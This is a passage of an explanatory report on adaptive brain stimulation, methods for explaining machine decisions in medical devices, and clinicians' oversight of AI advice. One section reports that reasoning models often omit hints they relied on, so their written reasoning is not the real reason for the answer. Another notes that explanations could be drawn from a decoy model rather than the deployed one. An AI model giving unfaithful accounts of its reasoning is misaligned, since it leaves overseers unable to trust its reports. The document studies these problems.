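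The neurologist in that case had asked about gambling, drinking and other changes at every visit. The caregiver had always answered no, and understood why the neurologist was asking only when the behavior began. Many participants had not known before surgery that DBS could affect personality. Some caregivers could not attend appointments because of work, and one said that medication and the machine took up most of the appointment time. Patients may also be reluctant to report the problem. One caregiver was relieved when an episode ended, but said the patient found its end terrible "because he felt great".

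### Are relatives more reliable than patients?

Relatives often report changes that patients do not. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation outcomes* studied patients with electrodes in that region. Before surgery, patients, caregivers and clinicians rated the patient's personality similarly. Afterwards, the caregivers' and clinicians' ratings got significantly worse, while the patients' own ratings did not. On one overall measure, where higher scores meant more problems with apathy, disinhibition and planning, the figure was 3.7 from patients and 11.7 from their families. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* recommends asking someone close to the patient, because the changes can be subtle or short-lived and the patient may be unaware of them.

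But relatives miss things too. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* found no systematic difference between patients' and caregivers' reports. On one standard questionnaire, five patients scored above the cutoff for an impulse control disorder, but their caregivers' answers crossed it in only two of those cases. The result is plausible, since online gambling is easier to hide from a spouse than a month of shouting, but the study looked at people with Parkinson's disease in general rather than those with DBS.

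A relative may also feel the strain before they can say what has changed. *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms* compared patients who developed psychiatric symptoms from stimulation with patients who did not. Six weeks after surgery, caregivers of those who developed symptoms had a heavier burden, but the two groups of caregivers did not differ significantly in how they rated the patients' impulsiveness. A clinic that asked only about impulsiveness could have missed the problem, so it makes sense to also ask how the caregiver is coping.

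Severe reactions like these are the exception. *Psychiatric Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease Patients* followed 14 people for a year after surgery and found that impulsivity scores rose by 9% on average, while anxiety scores fell by 29%. In *A Mixed-methods Study of Deep Brain Stimulation's Temporal Impact*, Spagnolo and Spitale (2025) compared 18 people who had lived with DBS for between one and ten years, and found much the same satisfaction in the newer and more experienced groups. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians can often reverse mania by lowering the stimulation or moving it to a higher contact. The symptoms sometimes persist after the stimulator is off, the review adds, and drugs may then help. A device may therefore have started a problem even if pausing it brings no improvement.

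### From fixed to adaptive stimulation

None of this evidence about mood and judgment comes from adaptive devices. Adaptive devices stimulate the same brain regions with the same kind of current, so they can presumably cause the same symptoms, but the 4% to 15% figure may not apply to them.

The rate could be lower because a clinician has tested the upper limit on the current and the patient spends only part of the time near it. The adaptive modes described earlier also change the strength of the stimulation while keeping it on the same contacts, whereas the man who grabbed the waitress had reacted to a change of contact.

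Harm from an adaptive device could still take longer to recognize. Gilbert and colleagues' interviewee knew what was wrong because someone had turned up her stimulator that day. Several of the episodes described above began during or soon after a programming session, when clinicians were present or there was a recent change to suspect. But an adaptive device can raise the current at home, when no clinician is present and the patient has had no recent programming session. A mood that rises and falls with the current could also look like the ordinary effect of levodopa doses. A clinician who tests the upper limit for an hour, mainly for its effect on movement, will not learn how two weeks near that limit would affect the patient's judgment.

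### Benjamin Stecher's account

Benjamin Stecher, who has Parkinson's disease, had long championed adaptive DBS as the next step for brain stimulation. On September 12, 2026, he described problems with his own device in a post on his blog, *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (Tomorrow Edition, 2026). For several weeks, the device had frequently dropped to the lowest current his clinic's settings allowed, because it was not detecting a strong enough beta signal. He calls this "railing low". The low current suited him when he was asleep but was too weak for an active day.

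He became slower than he had been for some time, and his range of motion shrank. His speech was more slurred, he shuffled more, and he had more episodes of freezing, when a person's feet seem stuck to the floor. He also fell a few times.

Stecher could not fix this with a small adjustment. He writes that the adaptive mode does not let patients make the minor changes they could make with continuous stimulation, so each change requires an appointment. The Percept's handset allows some adjustment, but Stecher does not name his model or describe how his clinic programmed it, so the reason for the difference is unclear. He wants patients to have some control over the settings, partly to spare neurologists routine requests.

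His one effective option was to switch the device back to continuous stimulation, which he found easy. By the time he wrote the post, he had done so "for now" to get reliable manual control. But he admits to a pang of guilt whenever he switches, because his clinical team spent hours on the adaptive settings. A patient who knows what is wrong and how to fix it can still hesitate for fear of seeming ungrateful. Clinics could reduce that fear by telling patients in advance that switching back is an ordinary part of treatment.

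In a note at the end of the post, the neurologist Alfonso Fasano replies that adaptive DBS can do more than detect beta frequencies and that "we're learning new tricks daily". He may well be right, and if so, better programming could help someone in Stecher's position. His reply also confirms that specialists are still learning how to use a treatment that patients already have.

Stecher is the best witness to his falls, the adjustments he could not make and his guilt about switching back. But his post is one patient's report, so it cannot show how often other patients have the same trouble. It also does not prove that low stimulation caused all his symptoms, since a change in medication or in the disease could make someone slower too. He published no recordings, and he wrote too soon after switching back to report whether the falls had stopped. Low stimulation is still a plausible explanation,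 because Busch and colleagues also found currents stuck at a limit and lower limits that were too low for some of their patients.

He was also in a nearly ideal position to notice harm. The symptoms were physical, he had felt them before, his judgment was intact and he understood the technology well. In terms of the timing inequality, he attributed the problem quickly and could act at home, but he still fell several times before he gave up on the adaptive mode. A patient who had never heard of the beta signal might have assumed that the disease was getting worse and waited for the next appointment.

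### Early warning from recordings

Devices can also shorten these delays, because a recording may reveal trouble before the patient or the doctor sees it. The strongest example is the depression study by Alagapan and colleagues, which had usable brain recordings from six of its ten patients. The team trained a neural network to tell apart recordings from the first four weeks of stimulation, when the patients were still ill, and the last four, when they had recovered. They then reduced the difference to a single score, which was higher when brain activity looked more like it did during illness.

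The researchers trained the system on the five patients with a typical recovery and tested it on the sixth, who had relapsed after four months in remission. The system's score crossed the threshold for illness in week 12, but the standard interview-based rating scale did not show the relapse until week 17. This patient was already seeing a psychiatrist every week, so more frequent appointments would probably not have revealed the relapse much sooner. The score settled only after three increases in voltage.

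Five weeks' warning would be very useful, but the team calculated it afterwards, and nobody used the score to treat the patient. The figure also comes from only one relapse. After detecting one relapse out of one, a method could still have a true detection rate as low as 2.5%, going by the usual 95% confidence interval. In the patient who relapsed, the score agreed with the rating scale in 75% of weeks, compared with more than 90% in the other five patients. The team also turned the stimulation off briefly for each recording, because the pulses interfere with the signal.

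False alarms matter as much as missed relapses. Suppose a score gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks and a patient relapses once in two years. Over those 104 weeks, the clinic would get about five false alarms for one relapse. If the clinic raised the stimulation after every alarm, the warning system could cause the side effects it was meant to prevent. Phoning the patient would be safer.

The score and the rating scale can also disagree without either being wrong. In another patient, the score indicated a stable recovery well before the rating scale did. The psychiatrist's notes confirmed that the patient's anxiety had increased while the core symptoms of depression had not. The score may have been accurate about the depression, but a clinic that followed it alone could have overlooked the anxiety.

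Similar work has used other brain regions. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2025 overview, describes a 2021 experiment in which a person with depression had an RNS implant. Its detections of fast activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, were 87% predictive of whether the symptoms were severe. In a later trial in Shanghai, doctors screened 524 people and included 26. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* reports that the team used recordings from soon after surgery to predict who would benefit. This is a different task from detecting later that a particular patient is getting worse, though the trial's later wireless recordings come closer to that. According to Fleeting and colleagues, a slow rhythm called theta was associated with depression symptoms, but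 it also tracked passing anxiety, which could cause false alarms. An October 2026 editorial, *Bridging electrophysiological markers from preclinical to clinical neuropsychiatric research*, says that such markers need replication and independent validation before they guide decisions about individual patients.

In the depression study, a psychiatrist set the voltage, so the recording could be used to check the treatment independently. The beta signal in adaptive DBS can't be used this way because it also controls the current. As with a pacemaker's markers, a useful warning has to come from a second source. Stecher suggests wearable sensors, which can measure gait, tremor and involuntary movements directly. They would be less helpful for detecting a change of character, and a phone call to the family may work better for that.

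Some warnings could come without a new biomarker. An implant that logs its own current already records when the current has spent most of the day at its lower limit. If that record reached the clinic within a day or two, someone could ask the patient, before any fall, how they were walking.

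## Can explanation methods show why a learned rule acted?

A clinician who suspects that an adaptive device caused harm will want to know why it acted. If the device uses a learned rule, even someone with every parameter and a perfect recording may see only thousands of multiplications. Researchers have developed explanation methods to turn that arithmetic into something a person can understand.

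*Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Vilone, 2024) sorts explanation methods by the question each one answers, such as how much an input contributed to the output, or what would happen if that input changed. Some methods describe how a model behaves in general, while others explain a single output. A clinician investigating a patient's fall needs the second kind, because a list of the inputs that matter on average doesn't show what the device did when the patient fell.

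### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. Many methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In an explanation, the inputs replace the participants and the output replaces the proceeds. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating these values.

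The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have reference values, such as their averages. The last bracket is the change in output from adding input i to S. The factor in front of it weights that change so that the total equals the average change over every possible order of adding the inputs.

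A detector might calculate its score as 2 × beta + gamma, where beta and gamma are measurements of two brain rhythms. Gamma is activity faster than about 30 cycles per second. On average, beta is 1 and gamma is 3, so the average score is 5. One afternoon, beta is 3 and gamma is 2, so the score is 8.

| Values used | Beta | Gamma | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both average | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Actual beta, average gamma | 3 | 3 | 9 |
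| Average beta, actual gamma | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both actual | 3 | 2 | 8 |

With two inputs, every weight in the formula is one half:

- Beta: ½ × (9 − 5) + ½ × (8 − 4) = +4
- Gamma: ½ × (4 − 5) + ½ × (8 − 9) = −1

The contributions add up to 3, the rise from 5 to 8. High beta raised the score, and slightly below-average gamma lowered it.

In this detector, beta adds 4 whether it goes first or second. If the score were beta × gamma instead, beta would add 6 when it went first and 4 when it went second, so its Shapley value would be 5. Neural networks contain many such interactions. The number of sets of inputs doubles with each extra input. Five inputs require 32 calculations, but 64 would require about 18 billion billion, so methods for large models rely on sampling and approximations.

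The answer also depends on which recording is used as the reference. A recording with a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1 also has a score of 5. Compared with that recording, the afternoon's contributions are +2 from beta and +1 from gamma, so gamma now seems to have raised the score.

When inputs are correlated, so that gamma tends to be high when beta is high, a method can also replace a missing gamma with the value expected given the actual beta. Suppose the expected gamma is 5 when beta is 3, and the expected beta is 0.5 when gamma is 2. The contributions are then +5.5 and −2.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this approach gives the same results as using overall averages only when the inputs are independent. All three pairs of numbers are correct Shapley values for the same detector on the same afternoon, so "+4" means little to a clinician who does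 not know what values the method compared the readings with.

### Surrogates and counterfactuals

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a complicated one. LIME, a well-known surrogate method, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, often a weighted sum, to the results. Near a beta of 3 and a gamma of 2, a good surrogate for the beta × gamma detector would be 2 × beta + 3 × gamma − 6, which gives the correct score of 6 at that point. At the average beta of 1 and gamma of 3, the surrogate gives 5 but the detector's real score is 3, so a clinician who used the surrogate to predict the device's behavior on an ordinary day would get it wrong.

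This surrogate gives gamma more weight than beta, whereas the Shapley values for the same detector are +5 for beta and −2 for gamma. The surrogate's weights describe how small changes from the present values would affect the score, while the Shapley values describe how much each input contributed to the score's difference from its usual level. Both are correct, but they would seem contradictory on a screen that labeled both "importance".

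A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the first detector triggers stimulation at a score of 7 or more, it would not have triggered that afternoon if beta had been below 2.5, or if gamma had been below 1. This is easy to understand and helps a clinician judge how far to move the threshold, but it does not show that lowering the patient's beta would help the patient. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that counterfactuals can identify inputs that affect the model's output but not the condition it is supposed to predict.

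Developers can also build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs. Anyone who has the average values and the formula 2 × beta + gamma can work out the +4 and −1 without an explanation method.

### Symptom or artifact?

A contribution of +4 from beta shows how much the beta reading added to the rule's output. It doesn't show whether the reading came from stiffness or from electrical noise caused by a movement, because the detector received the same number either way. For the Berlin patient whose movements inflated the readings, an attribution would have correctly identified high beta but not the noise behind it.

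Attribution can also make a good rule look bad. Suppose an implant has a brain channel that picks up beta plus movement noise, and a motion sensor that picks up only the noise. A well-trained rule subtracts the sensor reading from the channel reading. While the patient is fidgeting, the channel reads 550 and the sensor reads 350, so the rule correctly estimates beta at 200. Relative to a quiet period with readings of 200 and 0, the brain channel contributes +350 and the motion sensor −350. A clinician who sees these contributions might conclude that the device is responding to movement, when the rule is removing movement noise from the beta estimate.

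This motion sensor is what Haufe and colleagues call a suppressor, an input that improves the prediction although it has no statistical association with the target. According to their paper, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals can all assign importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values this may depend on how the method fills in missing inputs. Some newer methods avoid this under defined conditions. No method can avoid it by examining the model alone, because an input's role depends on how the inputs and the target are related in the data.

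Attribution can help expose a questionable rule when combined with outside knowledge. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) examined a model that used electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of brain activity from the scalp, to distinguish people with depression from healthy people. The attributions assigned considerable importance to gamma activity across the head. Ma and Wang concluded that the model's evidence probably included activity from outside the brain. They could suspect this only because they knew that scalp muscles and tiny eye movements produce signals in the same frequency range.

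### Do explanations match the model?

An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed, even if it cannot interpret the signal. A common test of faithfulness is to hide the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes more than when researchers hide random inputs. A misleading explanation can pass this test because hiding a suppressor, an input that the model uses only to cancel noise in other inputs, also makes the model worse.

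Researchers have doubted for several years that explanations faithfully reflect how a model reaches its predictions. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Other researchers showed that they could change an explanation almost at will while barely changing the prediction. Sarpong and Commey summarize a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

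A company could also manipulate explanations by connecting the explanation software to a better-behaved model than the one that makes the decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that the explanation would then be faithful to the wrong model. A hospital that could only send inputs and read outputs might never detect this, but an inspector with access to the deployed model's parameters would have a much better chance.

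Recent work on heart signals suggests that explanations can be unreliable even when nobody manipulates them. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on neural networks that recognize nine kinds of ECG finding. For each finding, they trained ten copies of a network on the same recordings with different random starting values. The networks were accurate, but for most methods the explanations from different copies had a mean correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65.

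The most consistent method, SmoothGrad, reached 0.82. It was also one of three methods whose explanations still somewhat resembled the originals after the team replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers. Some of its consistency may therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat rather than anything the network learned. The team ran this check on only one network.

Some instability is unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, two neighboring contacts on an electrode may record almost the same rhythm. One round of training may produce a model that relies mainly on the left contact, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the right. A ranking that always puts the same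 contact first is wrong about one of these models, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. Declaring a tie would keep the ranking stable, but it would no longer rank every input.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the explanations of 25 or more retrained models and accepting ties in the rankings. This helps a researcher who wants to know which signals matter in general, but it is less useful to a patient, whose implant runs one particular model that the average may not describe. The theorem does not cover explanations of single decisions, which can be unstable for other reasons.

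*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether grouping a continuous input, age, into bands changes a model's explanations. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in some conditions up to 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP explanation with no change of class. The sizes of the inputs' contributions changed more than their order of importance. With LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than grouping age did. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise reports that models that make the same predictions can have different SHAP explanations. A manufacturer's software update could therefore leave treatment almost unchanged but give clinicians a different explanation for it.

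*GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between explanation methods to interactions between inputs and to correlated inputs. To reduce it, the paper divides the possible inputs into regions where these effects are small and the methods agree. This could help a clinician judge when to trust an explanation, though methods that agree can still be wrong.

### Explaining a moment

An adaptive device acts at a particular time, so a useful explanation has to identify the stretch of signal that triggered it. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, tried to do this with EEGs from 140 people, half of whom had depression. Their classifier was right about 91% of the time, but the attributions to short stretches of signal were too unstable to interpret, so they averaged the attributions over time and compared electrodes instead.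 DeepSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, still agreed only weakly with the other methods, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.44, while two of the others had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

Ma and Wang found a similar pattern when they applied six explanation methods to five large EEG models. The explanations were generally more accurate about which electrodes affected a model's output than about which time segments did. For one model, four methods ranked the time segments in roughly the order of their effect on the output (a correlation of 0.8), while two ranked them in nearly the reverse order (−0.7 and −0.9). That model divided each recording into only five segments, so even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

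Occlusion, one of the two methods with a reversed order, hides parts of the input and measures the effect. The faithfulness test also hid parts of the input, by replacing them with noise, so the answer may depend on what researchers put in place of the missing signal. Occlusion was the most faithful method for one model's electrodes, with a correlation of 0.991, but had a correlation of −0.412 for another's. A manufacturer would have to test the explanations on its own device's model rather than rely on a method's reputation.

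These experiments used scalp recordings, mostly to sort people or recordings into categories. Implants record closer to the source of the signal and have fewer channels, so explanations might work better for them. But a method can explain a past decision only if somebody kept the inputs, and the Percept's ten-minute averages are too coarse to explain a brief change in current.

### Explanations in neurotechnology research

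Few researchers who use AI in adaptive neurotechnology have tried to explain their models. In *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2010 and January 2025 and found that only 14 (about 9%) used an explanation method.

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | 6 |
| SHAP | 4 |
| Feature relevance | 2 |
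| Grad-CAM, which highlights influential parts of a neural network's input | 1 |
| Generative causal explanation | 1 |

The generative causal explanation comes from the depression study by Alagapan and colleagues, whose recordings gave early warning of a relapse.

The share of studies that explained what a device did is even lower than 9%. One of the 14 studies identified factors, such as age and body mass index, that helped predict complications of DBS surgery. Others explained predictions of how severe a patient's tinnitus or obsessive-compulsive disorder was. The review lists only one of the 14 under adaptive DBS, and that study used its technique to select inputs for a model, which is not quite the same as explaining an output.

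Some of the other 91% may still be readable without a separate explanation. The review excluded simple threshold rules, but 30 of its studies used linear discriminant analysis, which produces a weighted sum, and 34 used models based on decision trees.

Schopp and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to hardware. Implants have little spare memory, processing power or battery capacity, and producing explanations takes extra computation. Several studies propose moving heavy computation to the cloud, which would reduce the load on the implant but send brain data outside the body. The review also finds that developers often design explanation methods to help themselves improve a model, so the explanations may not suit a clinician.

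### Written reasons for an insulin dose

Language models can produce explanations that are much easier to read than a list of contributions. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes an insulin controller that writes a reason for each dose. Sarkar trained a neural network by reinforcement learning on simulated patients. Software then converted the network's inputs, such as the current glucose, its trend and the insulin still active, into text and paired each description with the dose the network had chosen. Sarkar used these pairs to train two language models to produce similar doses.

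No real patient has used the controller. In tests on ten virtual adults, the better language model, which received no information about meals, kept glucose in the target range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the original network and 69.8% for a simulation of conventional treatment with human error. But extreme glucose levels, below 40 or above 600 milligrams per deciliter, occurred at a rate of 1.60% with the language model and 0.35% with conventional treatment. In virtual adolescents, conventional treatment did better on both measures.

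Sarkar also generated explanations for 100 varied scenarios. Human evaluators judged more than 90% of them consistent with the sensor data and with good practice in diabetes education. Sarkar calls this an expert evaluation but does not say how many evaluators there were.

In one of the examples, the evaluation calls the controller's explanation "outstanding" even though it does not fit the data well. The current glucose is 165, the trend label reads "falling", and the earlier readings are listed as 150, 130 and 200. The controller gives no insulin and explains that glucose is dropping fast. Another example, in which glucose is rising, lists the most recent of the earlier readings first. If this list uses the same order, glucose went from 200 to 130, then rose to 150 and 165. The "falling" label fits the latest change only if the list starts with the oldest reading.

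The explanation also suggests that the last dose may have been too strong, and recommends a small snack if the fall continues. A user who believed it might draw the wrong conclusion about their insulin. The language model may have repeated a label from the conversion software. If so, the explanation matches its input but is still misleading.

### Does the stated reason cause the dose?

An explanation can be consistent with the data even if it played no part in setting the dose. The original network produced only doses, so it gave the language model no explanations to copy. The language model's explanations draw on what it had already learned about diabetes from other text. They may describe why a sensible clinician would give such a dose, but not why the network or the language model produced it.

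A language model writes its text one piece at a time, so later words cannot affect earlier ones. Sarkar describes the output as an "action-rationale sequence". If the dose does come before the written explanation, the explanation cannot have caused it.

Later steps can make an explanation less accurate. A separate safety layer checks each dose against fixed limits and may reduce or cancel it. If the language model writes that it is giving 1.5 units and the safety layer cuts the dose to 0.8, the explanation is wrong about what the patient received, unless the software writes a new one. For practical use, Sarkar suggests that a smaller model could set the doses while the explanations run separately on a phone. The patient might then read one model's explanation of another model's decision. Sarkar's design sensibly does not treat an explanation as evidence that a dose is safe, and it flags outright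 contradictions, such as a large dose alongside an explanation that glucose is falling rapidly.

Research on language models gives further reason for caution. Developers often have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning could influence the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question. Reasoning models that had relied on the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The paper also reports its own experiments, which inserted errors into the reasoning to test whether the rest of the output followed them. The reasoning's influence depended on the difficulty of the task.

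*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead removed one step at a time from each model's written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In the general-purpose models it tested, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. Newer models have replaced many of those tested. An unnecessary step is not always a false one, because a model may be able to reach the same answer in two ways. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model's written reason is the real one.

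A developer could test the insulin controller similarly. If an explanation attributes a small dose to the 0.8 units of insulin still active, the developer can change that figure to zero, keep everything else the same, and check whether the dose rises. If it doesn't, the explanation cited a figure that had no effect on the dose. Repeating this test across many scenarios would show much more about faithfulness than asking people whether the explanations sound right.

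### Readable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the user does not know which 10% it gets wrong. Users of a readable model avoid this problem because they can read the rule itself. Rudin also argued that when the inputs are meaningful, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones, partly because developers can find and correct mistakes.

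Readable models may lose accuracy on harder problems. Schopp and colleagues report that more complex models typically outperform linear ones, and that researchers still choose deep learning for some difficult uses, such as deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Even a readable type of model can become too large for any clinician to follow. Sarkar notes that a decision tree might need thousands of nodes to match an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning.

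Haufe and colleagues think the supposed trade-off is misleading, because even a simple model can be hard to interpret. The rule in the motion sensor example is a single subtraction, but a reader who does not know what the sensor measures could still mistake the rule's purpose. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few inputs leaves less to investigate.

There is a strong case for using readable models in most implants. A weighted sum of five inputs has six numbers to set, including the cutoff, and needs five multiplications per decision. A small neural network with the same inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units has 1,281 parameters and needs 1,216 multiplications. Studies in Schopp and colleagues' review report that more sophisticated seizure detectors shorten battery life, and one study proposes a compact type of decision tree as a readable alternative that uses few resources.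 The energy saving may be modest in an implant that uses most of its power for stimulation, but the simpler rule is still easier to check and adjust.

Opaque models are also easier to understand when they have few inputs. If a neural network uses only the current levels of beta and gamma, the manufacturer can try 100 levels of each and plot all 10,000 outputs on one chart. A clinician could read the chart without knowing anything about the network's parameters. With five inputs, the same approach would need 10 billion outputs, so it soon becomes impractical as developers add channels or earlier readings.

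An opaque model should be used only if it does clearly better than a readable one on recordings from the kind of patients who will use it. Suppose a readable detector catches 900 of 1,000 seizures and a neural network catches 920. The extra 20 matter, but so does how hard each detector is to update when a patient's seizures start in a new pattern. A clinician may be able to add the pattern to the readable detector at the next appointment, while the network may need new training data and another round of testing. If the network caught 990, it could easily be the better choice despite the harder updates.

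The case is weaker for insulin. A pump can share computation with a phone, and Sarkar's controller uses 36 numbers, covering an hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals at five-minute intervals. A weighted sum of that many numbers is hard to read, and the body's response to insulin is not linear. But a controller can still report the quantities it used. OpenAPS saves a forecast with each decision, and that forecast comes from the calculation itself, unlike a language model's explanation.

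## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

Even a faithful explanation protects a patient only if someone who reads it acts differently when the device is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and letting them accept or reject it. The results depend heavily on what they measure. If a machine is right 90% of the time and people do worse on their own, anything that persuades people to follow it will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its errors. A better test of oversight than accuracy compares how often people reject wrong advice with how often they reject correct advice.

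### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and to ignore, or not look for, information that contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and others later documented it in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to.

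The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?* of how much wrong suggestions mislead radiologists comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were also less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but their drop was smaller, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

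People can agree with a wrong suggestion without having been influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in a random selection of the consultations. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Doctors who could not see the suggestion cannot have copied it, so they must have made the same mistake independently. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant improved diagnosis. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and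 at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

People who supervise a system that is usually right can also become less aware of what it is doing. Someone who sets every dose has to keep track of the last dose, the current glucose level and what they expect to happen next. A supervisor can stop tracking these without immediate consequence, but then has to reconstruct the situation when something goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They treat this as a failure of self-control, which is one of their four conditions for effective oversight, so more information would not necessarily fix it.

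The treatment is partly meant to let patients pay less attention, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for being slow to notice a fault.

### Biased advice about lung patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of AI explanations in medicine. In the study, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician was meant to see three predictions from an ordinary AI model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw explanations of the predictions.

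The explanations were heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on most. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction.

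| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore does not rule out a useful benefit, since 7.2 points would be more than half of the loss, but it makes it very unlikely that explanations recover all of it. Each clinician also saw only a few biased predictions, which gave them little opportunity to learn how the model behaved.

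### Drug doses in intensive care

Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This resembles an adaptive device's task more than diagnosis does, because the output is a dose and often has no agreed right answer.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 cases on a computer. For each case, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI dose, or an AI dose with a list of the inputs that had mattered most. Compared with no advice, the AI dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 milliliters an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. The explanation also made no clear difference to vasopressor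 doses, and doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the explained advice. These results suggest that the doctors reacted mainly to the recommended dose, but the experiment measured how much the advice influenced prescriptions, not whether explanations helped doctors catch wrong advice.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that did include dangerous advice. In a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher, 38 doctors each assessed six simulated patients. The doctors chose doses, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. Two of the six recommendations were for extreme, unsafe doses. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about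 to give it automatically.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe doses rises to 92% if asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as catching the error. The doctors did much better than the radiologists did with misleading mammogram suggestions. But the unsafe doses were meant to look wrong to most specialists, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them seem easier to catch than they would be in practice.

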